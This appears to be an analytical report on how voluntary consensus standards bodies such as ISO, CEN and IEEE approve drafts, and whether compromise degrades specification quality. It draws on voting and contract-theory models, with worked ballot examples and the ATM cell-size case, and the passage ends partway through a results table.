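# Voluntary consensus standards: how far they give up specification quality for agreement, and what the theory of committees says

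## How consensus standards are written and approved

A technical standard is a document that sets requirements for a product, process or test method, so that people who have never met can build, buy or check the same thing. Some standards fix dimensions, such as those of household plumbing fittings. Others govern conduct. Coglianese, in *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards*, quotes a fire code provision that bans open-flame devices inside crop mazes. The lack of a standard can cause serious losses. When a large fire broke out in Baltimore in 1904, crews who came from other cities to help could not connect their hoses to the local hydrants, and the city lost 1,526 buildings.

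The Baltimore case appears in the National Research Council's *Standards, Conformity Assessment, and Trade* (1995), which sorts standards by how they arise. A de facto standard emerges when one firm's product spreads so widely that other firms have to conform to it, as the IBM personal computer did in the 1980s. Governments set mandatory standards. A voluntary consensus standard comes from a committee of producers, customers, technical experts and sometimes regulators, who redraft a text until they broadly agree on it.

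Standards bodies run these committees. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have national bodies as members, and each country has one vote. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts. In the United States, hundreds of engineering societies, trade associations and other private groups write standards, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits many of them. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) work mainly through individual experts. Firms also form consortia, which write specifications under their own membership and voting rules.

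### How voluntary the standards are

Publishing a voluntary standard does not oblige anyone to follow it, but in practice firms often have little choice. A buyer can write the standard into a contract. The National Research Council points out that for a large manufacturer's suppliers, such a clause is as mandatory as a government's purchasing rules. Courts can also use a standard in tort cases to establish the duty of care a firm owed.

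Lawmakers can also make a standard binding by incorporating it by reference, which means the law names the document without copying its text. Many American building codes do this with parts of the National Electrical Code, which a private non-profit writes. Coglianese notes that the standards body keeps its copyright, so people may have to pay to read what the law requires of them. The European Union takes a softer approach with harmonised standards, under which firms that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the law.

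Law also affects how committees decide. In *Consensus in Internet Standards*, Nottingham (2024) says standards bodies work by consensus partly because of an EU regulation, World Trade Organization recommendations and the US government's Circular A-119. The circular, which the White House budget office revised in 2016, sets federal policy on the use of voluntary consensus standards (OMB, 2016).

### What counts as consensus

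None of the main definitions of consensus requires unanimity. They differ on whose objections count, how much support is enough, and how the committee must treat people who still disagree.

The current edition of the ISO/IEC *Directives, Part 1* (2026) defines consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". Opposition counts only if it comes from an important part of the interests concerned, and the process must seek to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* guidance uses the same definition and defines unanimity as the absence of negative votes.

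Under the ISO/IEC rules, opposition counts as "sustained" only if the objector voiced it at minuted meetings and an important part of the concerned interest maintained it. The committee's leaders decide case by case whether an objection qualifies. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they need not succeed, and the objectors have no veto.

ANSI defines consensus as "substantial agreement" among the parties whom a standard directly and materially affects. Its definition, as quoted in LIA's *Z136 Consensus Process* on an American laser safety committee, requires more than a simple majority and an effort to resolve all objections. The ISO/IEC definition sets no numerical minimum, and neither does Circular A-119 in the passage that Nottingham quotes. The circular refers to general agreement and emphasizes procedure, requiring a standards body to consider comments and objections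 through fair, impartial, open and transparent processes.

The IETF has no formal membership, so it has no defined set of voters to count. Its working groups look for "rough consensus", which the chair judges. Under its guidelines, 51% of a group falls short of rough consensus and 99% exceeds it, and chairs should not judge which view is dominant by volume or persistence. In a later IETF document, Pete Resnick adds that objectors should get a reasoned explanation of why the group will not accommodate their concern.

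Under these rules, the effect of a lone expert's sound technical objection would depend on the organization. An ISO committee's leaders could decide that one expert is not an important part of the interests concerned, record the objection and proceed. An IETF chair could also proceed, but would have to answer the substance of the objection. At the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), where consensus means no sustained objection from anybody, the expert's objection would prevent consensus, though the chair may still record a decision despite the dissent.

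### From proposal to publication

When a national body proposes an international standard, such as one for testing a product, ISO and IEC now handle the proposal under a single rulebook, in force since 5 October 2026 according to a letter from ISO (2026) to its committees. The relevant committee's P-members, the countries that have committed to participate actively in its work, normally have 12 weeks to vote. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four of them (five in larger committees) must also nominate experts to do the work.

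Those experts form a working group, or join an existing one, and write a working draft. The committee's secretariat then circulates a committee draft for eight to 16 weeks of comment. The committee has to respond to every comment, and further drafts follow until the chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus. If in doubt, the chair may rely on a two-thirds vote.

In the enquiry that follows, all national bodies, including those outside the committee, have 12 weeks to vote and comment. If the draft passes and needs no technical change, it can go straight to publication. Otherwise the working group revises it, and the national bodies have six weeks to vote again, on a final draft whose technical content nobody may change. CEN and CENELEC follow a similar path, with a 12-week enquiry open to public comment and an eight-week formal vote. Their members must then adopt the European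 standard nationally, normally within six months, and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

An ISO or IEC project has 36 months to reach the approval stage, with one possible extension of up to a year, after which the central office cancels it. A committee that cannot agree in time can instead publish a Technical Specification or a Publicly Available Specification. A Technical Specification requires approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting but is not subject to the one-quarter limit on negative votes, while a Publicly Available Specification requires only a simple majority. Projects that fail to become standards therefore often end as one of these lower-status documents.

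### The voting rules

Approval thresholds differ between standards bodies. The table shows the example threshold from ANSI's requirements, but each ANSI-accredited developer may propose another method.

| Body | A draft passes if | Votes left out of the approval count |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | two-thirds of P-member votes are in favour, and no more than one-quarter of all votes are against | abstentions; negative votes without technical comments |
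| CEN | 55% of votes are in favour, from countries with 65% of the voting members' population | abstentions |
| CENELEC | a simple majority of votes and 71% of weighted votes are in favour | abstentions |
| IEEE | 75% of the group return ballots, fewer than 30% of those abstain, and 75% of the counted votes are in favour | abstentions; negative votes without comments |
| ANSI (example) | a majority of the committee votes, and two-thirds of the counted votes are in favour | abstentions |

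A monthly bulletin from ISO (2026) gives the threshold for approving a draft standard as 75% of the members casting a vote. This is equivalent to the one-quarter limit on negative votes, but it leaves out the separate two-thirds test for P-members. When several ISO committees wrote a draft jointly, that test used to count only the lead committee's P-members. In 2026, ISO decided to count the P-members of all the committees involved, with one vote per country.

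The European system is the most complicated. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), CEN weights each member's vote by population, from 13.61% of the total for Türkiye and 13.29% for Germany down to 0.06% for Iceland. CENELEC uses fixed weights from 3 to 29. If a draft fails among all members, both organisations recount only the votes of members from the European Economic Area (EEA), and the draft is adopted if it passes this second count.

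The second count can reverse the first. Suppose all 34 CEN members vote and only Germany, France and the United Kingdom oppose a draft. The draft gets 31 votes, but its three opponents hold 35.2% of the population, so support is 64.8%, just under the 65% threshold. In the second count, which covers only the 29 EEA members, Germany and France hold 33.3% of the population, so support is 66.7% and the draft passes. Germany and France must then adopt the standard although they opposed it, while the United Kingdom need not.

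For standards that the European Commission has requested, CEN and CENELEC always count the votes twice, once for the full membership and once for the EEA members alone. They began doing this on 10 July 2023 (CEN-CENELEC, 2023), and CEN's *Voting policy* traces the change to a 2022 EU regulation. If the full membership approves such a draft but the EEA members do not, it goes to the Technical Board, where the EEA members make the final decision by weighted vote. Countries outside the EEA can therefore add support to a requested standard, but they cannot block one that EEA members want.

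### One ISO ballot by hand

If all 30 P-members of a committee vote for or against a final draft, and no other country votes, a result of 20 to 10 meets the two-thirds test. The draft still fails, because ten negative votes are a third of the total and the limit is a quarter.

The one-quarter test requires at least three votes in favour for every vote against. If Y is the number of votes in favour and N the number against, N ≤ (Y + N)/4 simplifies to Y ≥ 3N. A result of 23 to 7 passes, but 22 to 8 fails with 73% support, because eight votes against require 24 in favour. When only P-members vote, approval therefore requires three-quarters of the votes, and the two-thirds test never affects the result.

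That changes when other countries vote, as they may at both the enquiry and the final ballot. Ten extra votes in favour would get the 20 to 10 draft approved, since the total becomes 30 to 10. A draft that splits the P-members 19 to 11 fails however many other countries support it, because 19 is less than two-thirds of 30. One extra negative vote would defeat the 23 to 7 draft, and 11 would defeat a draft that all 30 P-members support.

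Abstentions are not counted, but they can change the result. If one of the eight opponents in the 22 to 8 ballot abstains, the draft passes at 22 to 7. If three supporters in the 23 to 7 ballot abstain, it fails at 20 to 7. ISO and IEC encourage national bodies to abstain when they lack a national consensus or expert input, so whether a draft on an unfamiliar subject passes may depend on how the abstaining countries would otherwise have voted.

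Like an abstention, a negative vote without technical comments is not counted, so opponents have to give reasons. Committee leaders cannot dismiss doubtful comments on their own authority. If they and the national body disagree over whether a comment is technical, the question goes to the technical management board. A country may not vote yes on condition that the text changes. If it finds the draft unacceptable, it has to vote no and explain why. Since each such vote has to be offset by three in favour, a committee near the threshold has a strong reason to rewrite the disputed clause.

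### Objections, balance and appeals

IEEE has the most explicit procedure for answering objections. Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual*, a negative voter should propose changes specific enough to show what wording would change the vote to yes. The group handling comments must try to resolve each objection. It sends the unresolved ones, with its replies, back to all the voters, who may then change their votes. After a draft reaches 75% approval, new comments may address only changed passages, text that those changes affect, or points still in dispute. Once the required rounds are over, IEEE tells committees not to let the remaining objectors delay the draft for long, because it says it owes the majority prompt publication.

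These procedures would offer little protection if one side had filled the committee, so IEEE allows no interest category, such as producers or users, more than one-third of the voting group. ANSI (2025) gives the same one-third limit for safety standards and, for other standards, bars any category from holding a majority. But ANSI says only that a process "should" have balance. A developer that lacks it must make efforts to recruit the missing interests, and nobody has to test for dominance unless an affected party complains in writing. ANSI (2026) confirmed in February 2026 that these requirements remain in effect unchanged. ISO and IEC instead balance countries, and leave each national body to weigh the interests within its own country.

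ISO and IEC allow parties with sustained opposition to appeal. American developers must hear procedural appeals, including claims that a technical issue did not get due process. LIA explains that appeals in the laser safety committee do not cover the technical issues themselves, and that ANSI approves the process behind a standard but not its content. A poor specification can pass all these checks if the committee handled objections to it properly.

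### The complaint

That gap leaves room for an old complaint, that committees reach agreement by accepting weaker, vaguer or later specifications. Nottingham, who has chaired internet standards groups, makes a version of it, writing that consensus often produces a result that "no one is completely happy with". If a group in effect demands unanimity, one participant who refuses to compromise can stop it. If it pursues perfect agreement, it may end in "consensus by exhaustion", where most people tire and those with the most invested in the work make the decision.

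His example is QUIC, a protocol that carries web traffic. Network operators wanted its packets to reveal some information to the networks they cross, which some implementers and privacy advocates opposed. After long argument the group settled on the "spin bit", a small signal that software makers may include or leave out, though neither side was enthusiastic about it. On a few disputed points in another protocol, HTTP/2, the participants found they did not know enough to choose well and agreed to abide by a coin flip.

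Nottingham nevertheless uses both stories to defend consensus. The groups published their protocols, and people who disliked the outcome accepted it as legitimate because others had heard and understood their views. ISO/IEC similarly call consensus necessary for standards that will be "accepted and widely used". Even an excellent specification would not have connected the hoses in Baltimore if half the industry had ignored it.

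This defence of consensus is stronger on acceptance than on technical merit. Nottingham's cases are one participant's recollections of successful projects, so they cannot establish how often the same process stalls or how good the rejected alternatives were. Making the spin bit optional also has a drawback, because an operator cannot count on finding it. Whether that makes QUIC a worse standard depends on whether the group could otherwise have agreed to require the signal, agreed to leave it out, or reached no agreement at all.

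## What makes a specification good, and what compromise does to it

The complaint that committees produce weaker, vaguer or later specifications combines faults that can occur separately. For example, a weak requirement can still be clear, and an excellent one can arrive late. Judging how compromise affects a specification therefore requires knowing what a specification should do well.

### Stringency, precision and validity

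Specification quality has three parts. Stringency is how much a standard demands of those who follow it. Precision is how likely two competent assessors are to reach the same verdict when they apply the same text to the same case. Validity is how well meeting the requirement achieves the standard's purpose.

Precision is the easiest of these to quantify. If a share q of competent assessors would pass a product and the rest would fail it, two assessors picked at random agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². They agree 82% of the time when 90% would pass the product, and 50% of the time, the lowest possible figure, when opinion splits evenly.

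Suppose a standard for lawnmowers limits noise at the operator's ear to 120 decibels. The limit is precise, because any two assessors with a good meter would agree on the result, but it is lax, because nearly every mower would pass. It also does little to protect hearing, so its validity is low too. A lower limit would fix both problems, because noise is the right thing to measure.

A duty to "take every possible measure to prevent injury" sounds much stricter, but how strict it is in practice depends on who interprets it. One assessor might accept a blade guard while another insists on an automatic cut-off as well. Manufacturers who can choose their assessor will tend to choose the lenient one, and then they need to meet only the most permissive interpretation. A court hearing an injury claim might read the same words far more strictly.

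Suppose a fire test for curtains fixes the height of the flame, its distance from the fabric and the humidity of the room, but laboratories run it only on new fabric, and the flame retardant washes out within a year. Different laboratories would get the same results, and the pass mark could be strict, but curtains in people's homes would still burn. Raising the pass mark would not help much, because the test doesn't measure how the fabric burns after the retardant has washed out.

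The curtain test is also very detailed, meaning that it distinguishes many cases and conditions. A rule can be precise without being detailed. The fire code's ban on open-flame devices in crop mazes has hardly any detail, yet two inspectors would rarely disagree about it. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (2012) draws a related distinction between how finely a legal command separates types of behaviour and whether its content is set before or after people act.

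Acceptability and timeliness are also separate from quality. Acceptability is whether the affected parties will approve a standard and use it, and timeliness is whether it appears early enough for them to do so. Committees seek consensus largely to win acceptability, so if we counted acceptability as part of quality, we could not ask whether committees trade quality for acceptability.

In these terms, "weaker" refers to stringency, "vaguer" to precision and "later" to timeliness. The complaint omits validity, although that is the quality several common compromises damage most.

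### How compromise enters a text

A committee writing a standard for smoke alarms might split over the minimum volume at a set distance, with half the members wanting 75 decibels and the other half 85.

They could settle on 80. The requirement would be just as precise, since a meter can check 80 as easily as 85, but it would be less strict than the stricter proposal. Whether that does any harm depends on how many more sleepers each extra decibel wakes. If each one wakes a few more, 80 gives middling protection at a middling cost. But if most sleepers wake only at 85, manufacturers have to pay for a louder alarm that is hardly any safer.

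The members might also disagree about how the alarms in a house should signal to each other, and allow either of two radio protocols. Assessors could still check each alarm easily, but a householder who bought one of each kind would have two compliant alarms that could not set each other off. Options therefore harm validity when products have to work together. Allowing either battery or mains power does not harm it, as long as both run the alarm reliably.

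Options can be useful if someone else narrows them later. NIST, the US government's standards institute, published agreements for OSI, a family of international network protocols. For one network service, the agreements name one mandatory method and one additional option. Nottingham's *Bridging the Gap Between Standards and Policy* describes a European Commission proposal for a forum that would decide how to deploy existing internet security standards in Europe. The forum could not define new technology, so the original standards would already need to include the relevant options.

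In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. If the committee changes "the alarm shall have a backup battery" to "should have", an alarm without one complies. The standard becomes less stringent but no worse in other respects. This may not matter if large buyers restore the requirement in their contracts, or if the clause never suited some products, such as alarms that run only on batteries.

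Undefined words let members vote for the same sentence with different meanings in mind. Both camps could accept an "appropriate" volume. Such words make a standard less precise, and also less stringent where manufacturers choose their assessors. The harm is small in a trade whose members already agree on what the word means, but such agreement is less likely in a young field such as AI testing.

Narrowing the scope is harder to notice, because every remaining clause may be excellent. If hotel owners object, the committee can confine the standard to private houses. The requirements for houses stay the same, but the standard no longer serves its original purpose of waking people wherever they sleep. The omission does no harm if another standard covers hotels, and it may improve the document if the committee knew too little about hotels to write sensible requirements for them.

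Finally, the committee could drop the minimum volume and require each manufacturer to document how it chose one. Precision might rise, since an assessor can easily check whether the document exists. Validity would fall, because a manufacturer could document its choice well and still sell an alarm too quiet to hear. Requiring a process makes more sense where the right result varies too much between cases to specify, provided that following the process usually produces that result.

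### The ATM cell

The size of the ATM cell is a well-known example of splitting the difference in a telecommunications standard. Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM) carries phone calls, video and data over one network by cutting them into short cells of equal length. *Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM)*, an introduction to the technology, explains that the fixed format lets simple hardware process cells faster than software could. Around 1989 the CCITT, the international telecommunications committee now called ITU-T, had to decide how many bytes of content each cell would carry after its 5-byte header.

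Delegates from the United States wanted 64 bytes, which they thought balanced the needs of data and voice well. The Europeans wanted 32, because short cells suit voice. Most of the Europeans eventually accepted 64, but France and a few others held out, and the committee settled on 48, the midpoint.

Telephone voice at 64 kbit/s produces one byte every 125 microseconds, and the sender must fill a cell before sending it. A payload of B bytes therefore adds a delay of B × 0.125 milliseconds. Longer cells waste less capacity on headers, because the 5-byte header takes up 5/(B + 5) of each cell.

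| Payload | Header's share of the cell | Time to fill with voice |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bytes | 13.5% | 4 ms |
| 48 bytes | 9.4% | 6 ms |
| 64 bytes | 7.2% | 8 ms |

On these two measures, 48 bytes is a respectable compromise. Going from 32 bytes to 48 saves about two-thirds as much overhead as going to 64 would, and adds half as much delay.

But France wanted 32-byte cells so that calls could cross the country quickly enough to do without echo cancellers, which stop callers from hearing their own voices come back. This benefit depended on keeping the delay below a threshold. If the extra 2 milliseconds put long calls above it, France had to install the cancellers anyway and gained little from holding out against 64 bytes.

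For internet traffic, the 48-byte compromise may have been worse than either the 32-byte or the 64-byte proposal. In *Installed base momentum*, the network engineer Brian Carpenter (2023) recalls a 1991 report which found that, given the packet sizes then common on the internet, the worst possible cell size was about 50 bytes. Cell size matters because a packet's last cell often travels partly empty. Leaving aside any extra bytes that ATM adds to a packet, 50 bytes of data need two 48-byte cells, or 106 bytes with headers, compared with 74 bytes for two 32-byte cells and 69 for one 64-byte cell. For a 40-byte packet, the compromise does best, at 53 bytes against 74 and 69. The best size therefore depends on the mix of packets, and if Carpenter remembers correctly, the mix at the time was unfavourable to 48-byte cells.

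The middle value may also have forced every manufacturer to redesign its equipment, according to a mailing-list message that Dunn (1997) quotes with approval in *ATM*. Another complaint in the message is that 48 is not a power of two. Like Carpenter's, this is an informal recollection, and it gives no figures.

Any harm the compromise did to the ATM standard was to its validity. The standard was no less precise, since anyone can count 48 bytes, and its stringency was hardly affected, because a short cell is no more demanding than a long one. But the compromise avoided having two cell sizes, which would have required equipment to repack traffic wherever the networks met. In *The Impact of Competing Committee Standards*, Tineke Egyedi measures this sort of incompatibility by the number of one-way converters needed to link n standards or versions, which is n(n − 1). Two cell sizes would need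 two kinds of converter, and five would need 20.

### Products that comply but do not work together

Egyedi's count covers rival standards and successive versions of one standard. It leaves out products that implement the same standard differently, a third source of incompatibility that she mentions separately. Her example is Z39.50, a protocol for searching databases such as library catalogues. Two implementations can return different results for the same query. An organisation may face legal trouble if it later has to account for a decision that relied on a search and cannot reproduce the result.

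Some of the causes lie in the text. Egyedi and Dahanayake (2003), in *Difficulties implementing standards*, looked at the markup languages SGML and XML, the OSI protocols, and UML, a notation for designing software, and found errors, ambiguities, inconsistencies and parallel options. Ambiguous text is imprecise because competent readers can build different things from it. Parallel options can be precise and still defeat the standard's purpose, as with the two radio protocols for smoke alarms.

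A standard can also lose value after publication. Egyedi and Hudson (2005), in *A standard's integrity*, argue that a compatibility standard loses much of its value when firms adapt it, extend it or implement only parts of it, because nobody can then be sure that compliant products will work together. A better text might discourage these practices but could not rule them out.

Egyedi returned to the problem in *Standard-compliant, but incompatible?!* (2007), using an institutional analysis, three case studies and a debate among experts. She concluded that standards developers could address many of the causes of incompatibility, though some dilemmas have no easy solution. She also concluded that it makes little sense to treat writing a standard and implementing it as separate matters.

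This research is good evidence that flaws in a text can defeat a standard's purpose. It is much weaker evidence that compromise causes them, since a single author working in a hurry can also produce errors and inconsistencies. Parallel options look more like the result of a bargain, but a committee may include them because users have different needs. A handful of cases also cannot show how often either happens.

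### Reasons to leave text open

Open wording can be a sensible choice even when nobody disagrees. The usual account is Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Lawyers call a law a "rule" if its content is set before people act, as with a speed limit of 50 km/h, and a "standard" if a court sets the content afterwards, for example by deciding whether somebody drove at a reasonable speed. "Open norm" is a clearer name for the second kind here, since "standard" has another meaning in this report.

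Kaplow argues that rules cost more to create than open norms but less to interpret and apply. Suppose precise wording costs an extra F to write and lowers the cost of each assessment from v to r. Over n assessments, it pays for itself if n(v − r) is greater than F. Suppose the smoke alarm committee would have to spend €300,000 on research to replace "appropriate" with a number, and the number would save €1,000 per assessment. The research would pay for itself after 300 assessments, so it would not be worth funding for a product with only 20 models on the market, each assessed once.

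Kaplow also argues that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than an open norm whose content is settled later. Vague wording may therefore reduce compliance as well as raise the cost of assessment.

The argument for open norms depends on somebody eventually supplying their content, as courts do for laws. Giovanni Maggi, in the NBER Reporter's *Research Summary* (2011), notes that most trade disputes at the World Trade Organization concern vague provisions or points the agreement does not cover, and suggests that one role of its court may be to complete the agreement. Many technical standards have no such court. Unless the standards body publishes interpretations that assessors follow, two firms can read "appropriate" differently through hundreds of assessments. Kaplow's case for open norms is therefore weaker for these standards than for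 laws.

In an earlier paper, *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (2002), Pierpaolo Battigalli and Maggi distinguish two kinds of gap in contracts. A contract is rigid when its obligations do not vary enough with circumstances, and it leaves discretion when it does not specify behaviour in enough detail. Both can be optimal when describing circumstances and actions is costly.

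In a version of the model from *Contracting over Time when Writing is Costly* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2000), describing one circumstance or one action costs c. The full clause, "Fit a backup battery if and only if the alarm runs on mains power", describes one of each, so it costs 2c. The rigid clause, "Fit a backup battery", costs c, and writing no clause costs nothing. Let s be the net benefit when the manufacturer does the right thing, and suppose that 80% of alarms run on mains power. In a single period, the full clause is worth s − 2c. The rigid clause gives the right result only for mains alarms, so it is worth 0.8s − c. Writing no clause is worth nothing, because the model assumes that a party left free will do the wrong thing.

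Silence is therefore best when s is below 1.25c, the rigid clause when s is between 1.25c and 5c, and the full clause when s is above 5c. A well-written standard can thus be silent on minor matters and too rigid on moderately important ones, even when no factions have bargained over it.

Gaps can also be filled later. In *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2008), the parties to a contract may do best to start with a simple clause and later replace it with one that depends on circumstances. Battigalli and Maggi cite research showing that many American natural gas contracts gained such clauses over the years. A standards committee can do the same when it revises a standard, so a crude first edition may be a reasonable start.

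These models explain missing exceptions and missing clauses better than they explain vague words. Battigalli and Maggi assume that the parties and the courts share an unambiguous language. Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025), in *Contractibility Design*, come closer to explaining phrases such as "reasonable care". In their model, the party writing the contract pays for terms that would let it prove a breach. Even if drafting costs little, that party does best to sort a continuous range of actions into a finite number of categories. When the categories are already narrow, the gain from a further distinction shrinks with the cube of their width, while the cost shrinks only with the square, so at some point further drafting stops being worthwhile.

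Their upper limit on the number of categories does not depend on how much is at stake, which they use to explain why billion-dollar contracts can be as vague as small ones. Loose wording in an important clause of a technical standard is therefore not necessarily a sign of a bad bargain. But a text with three clearly marked tiers is precise even though it is coarse, so the result is mainly about detail rather than precision. In all these models, one party drafts the text, whereas a committee also needs the consent of rivals.

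### The complaint as an argument

The complaint that consensus standards give up quality for agreement assumes that members can block a draft, that the others change the text to win the blockers' support, and that these changes make it worse.

Members can block a standard, but seldom alone. In an ISO ballot where only 30 participating countries vote, blocking takes eight of them. The threat to block also carries weight only if the blockers can accept what happens when the committee agrees on nothing. Voting models can help show how much a group of a given size can get the committee to concede. An ISO committee may still choose to give way to a group too small to block, for the sake of wide adoption.

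The claim that committees win over objectors by changing the text to suit them is plausible, partly because the IEEE and ISO rules on negative votes encourage it. But an objector may be right, in which case the change improves the standard. Committees can also settle a dispute by adopting one side's whole proposal, or by tossing a coin, as the HTTP/2 group did.

The claim that compromise makes the text worse is the hardest to defend, because it depends on the alternative, as it did with QUIC's optional spin bit. A 48-byte cell was worse than either rival size for some packets and better for others, and it was probably better than two incompatible cell sizes. The claim is most convincing in particular cases, such as when a midpoint misses a threshold, when products that have to connect can implement different options, or when nobody has the authority to settle what an undefined word means.

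A standard may be vague because committee members compromised, or because precise rules take time and money to draft. If drafting effort is the cause, gaps should appear where cases are rare or research is expensive, and later editions should fill some of them. If compromise is the cause, vague words should appear in the clauses that members fought over, even where precise wording was available. Suppose an early draft of the smoke alarm standard said "85 decibels", and the committee changed this to "an appropriate volume" after a round of negative votes. Unless the comments showed that 85 was the wrong figure, drafting effort could not explain the change, because the committee had already written the number down.

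## What a larger required majority does to a standard

Approval thresholds range from a simple majority to about three-quarters of the votes, or to unanimity when a committee insists on full agreement. Two well-known economic models predict opposite effects of a higher threshold on a standard's quality. In one, a drafter tailors the text to win the votes it needs, so a higher threshold can weaken the standard, while in the other, members vote on drafts they do not control, and a higher threshold makes the adopted standard better but delays it.

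### Voting on a single scale

Suppose nine members have to decide how strict a standard should be, on a scale where 0 means no requirement. Member 1 prefers level 1, member 2 prefers level 2, and so on up to member 9. Each member's satisfaction falls steadily as the level moves away from their favourite in either direction, so economists call these preferences single-peaked. Suppose also that each member dislikes a level two steps too strict as much as one two steps too lax.

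If anyone may propose an alternative and a simple majority decides, level 5 wins. Members 5 to 9 prefer it to anything lower, and members 1 to 5 prefer it to anything higher. The general result, which Duncan Black published in 1948, is that the median voter's favourite outcome beats every alternative (as stated in Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991).

A higher threshold lets more levels survive once they are in place. If a change takes six votes, no proposal can replace a standard at any level from 4 to 6. If it takes seven, the range is 3 to 7, and under unanimity it is 1 to 9. Black later made the same point, writing that the larger the majority a committee needs, the less likely it is to alter the existing state of affairs (quoted in Compte and Jehiel, 2010, *On the Optimal Majority Rule*).

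Whoever writes the draft has some power over the result. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed what happens when only one party can make a proposal, such as a school superintendent who asks local voters to approve a budget. The voters compare the proposal with what happens if they reject it. They cannot hold out for the median voter's favourite budget, because nobody will offer it.

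Suppose the drafter of our standard wants it as strict as possible and the fallback is 0. A member whose ideal is level i will accept anything up to 2i, which is as far from i as the fallback is. (Indifferent members vote yes, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model.) To get k votes, the drafter needs the k members who want the strictest standards. The least strict of them, whose ideal is 10 − k, is the pivotal member, whose vote decides whether the draft passes. The highest level that can pass is therefore 2(10 − k).

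This result is in the table's second column. The other columns show results for a different drafter or a different fallback. The lax drafter's ideal is level 2.

| Votes needed | Strict drafter, fallback 0 | Lax drafter, fallback 0 | Strict drafter, fallback 4 | Lax drafter, fallback 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
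| 9 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

With a strict drafter and no existing standard, the complaint about consensus is correct, since each extra vote required lowers the standard by two levels of stringency. But the committee may welcome some of that reduction, because level 10 is stricter than any member wants and all nine would prefer level 9. Romer and Rosenthal found a similar result in an example with three voters and a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a budget that all three voters would rather cut. In the standards example, requiring seven or eight votes puts the result within one level of the median member's ideal, while requiring unanimity puts it three levels below.

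A lax drafter gets level 2 whatever the threshold. Seven of the nine members want something stricter but prefer level 2 to no standard, and member 1 is indifferent between the two. So if the firms that will have to comply write the draft, raising the threshold doesn't make it stricter. The other members would do better to get some control over the drafting.

### What happens if the vote fails

Suppose instead that an earlier edition at level 4 stays in force if the vote fails. A strict drafter who needs five votes can then raise the standard only to level 6, because member 5 prefers level 5 and will not accept a standard further from it than level 4 is. If six or more votes are needed, the drafter cannot raise the standard above level 4.

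Romer and Rosenthal's main point is that the worse the fallback, the more a drafter who wants a lot can get from the voters. They proposed Oregon's school budgets as a test. A school board there could spend up to a limit without asking the voters, and that limit depended on what the district had spent in 1916. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things equal, districts with a small 1916 base would spend more today, because their voters faced a worse result if they rejected the board's proposal.

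Under unanimity, a better fallback does the opposite, raising our strict drafter's result from 2 to 4. An existing standard can therefore limit a drafter who needs few votes and also keep a reluctant member from lowering the result.

The last column of the table shows a lax drafter trying to weaken a standard from level 7 to level 2. If the rules require five votes, the drafter can cut it to 3, and if they require six, to 5. If they require seven, as ISO's limit on negative votes does when nine votes are cast, the old edition stays in force. The same threshold that weakens a strict first edition can therefore later protect a strict standard from revision, which is good only if the old text is still right.

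Real drafters are usually less powerful than the one in this example, because members can comment on a draft and ask for level 5. Rosenthal (2012) says in *The Setter Model* that the model imposes "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Predicting a result requires specifying what the drafter and voters want, the procedure, how far ahead voters look and what everyone knows.

A drafter may also be more powerful than the example suggests. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), the drafter makes several proposals in turn, and each is voted on against whatever the earlier votes have put in place. If policies can vary in enough ways, the drafter gets its favourite outcome regardless of the original fallback, even though the voters look ahead. The nearest equivalent in standards is probably a series of amendments, each of which becomes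 the fallback for the next. Redrafting a single edition would not give the drafter this power, because a rejected draft leaves the fallback unchanged.

### Voting on drafts that members do not control

In Compte and Jehiel's model, each round brings a new draft at random, instead of one chosen by a drafter with an agenda. The members either adopt it or wait for another. They all care about some features of a draft, such as whether its test method works, but their preferences also differ, perhaps because a draft suits one firm's products better than another's.

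A draft is worth x + t to a member, where x is the quality that everyone values and t is the member's own taste. Both are random and independent from one draft to the next, and tastes are also independent across members. In Compte and Jehiel's example, x is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 3, and t anywhere between −1 and 1. Members discount each further round by a factor δ = 0.95, so a draft adopted one round later is worth 5% less. Never agreeing is worth 0.

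Let V be what a member expects to gain, on average, before seeing the next draft. Rejecting the current draft is then worth δV, and a member votes yes if

x + t ≥ δV.

In a large committee, the share of members who vote yes is almost exactly the probability that a random taste is at least δV − x. With tastes spread evenly from −1 to 1, that probability is (1 + x − δV)/2, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. If the approval threshold is a share α of the votes, the draft passes when

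x ≥ c, where c = δV + (2α − 1).

The term 2α − 1 is the extra quality that the voting rule requires. It is zero for a simple majority and half a point for a three-quarters majority. Under unanimity it is a full point, because the draft has to satisfy even a member with the strongest possible dislike of its particular features.

V in turn depends on the cut-off c. A draft passes with probability p = (3 − c)/4, and those that pass have an average quality of (3 + c)/2. If a draft fails, the committee is back where it started, one round later. Hence

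V = p(3 + c)/2 + (1 − p)δV, or V = [p(3 + c)/2] / (1 − δ + δp).

Combining this with the formula for c gives a quadratic equation. For a simple majority it is 0.11875c² − 0.7625c + 1.06875 = 0, and the root within the range of x is about 2.07. A draft therefore passes with probability 0.233, and the committee goes through 1/0.233, or about 4.3, drafts on average. The same calculation for other thresholds gives these results:

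| Threshold | Cut-off c | Average quality adopted | Expected number of drafts | Net value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.07 | 2.53 | 4.3 | 2.18 |
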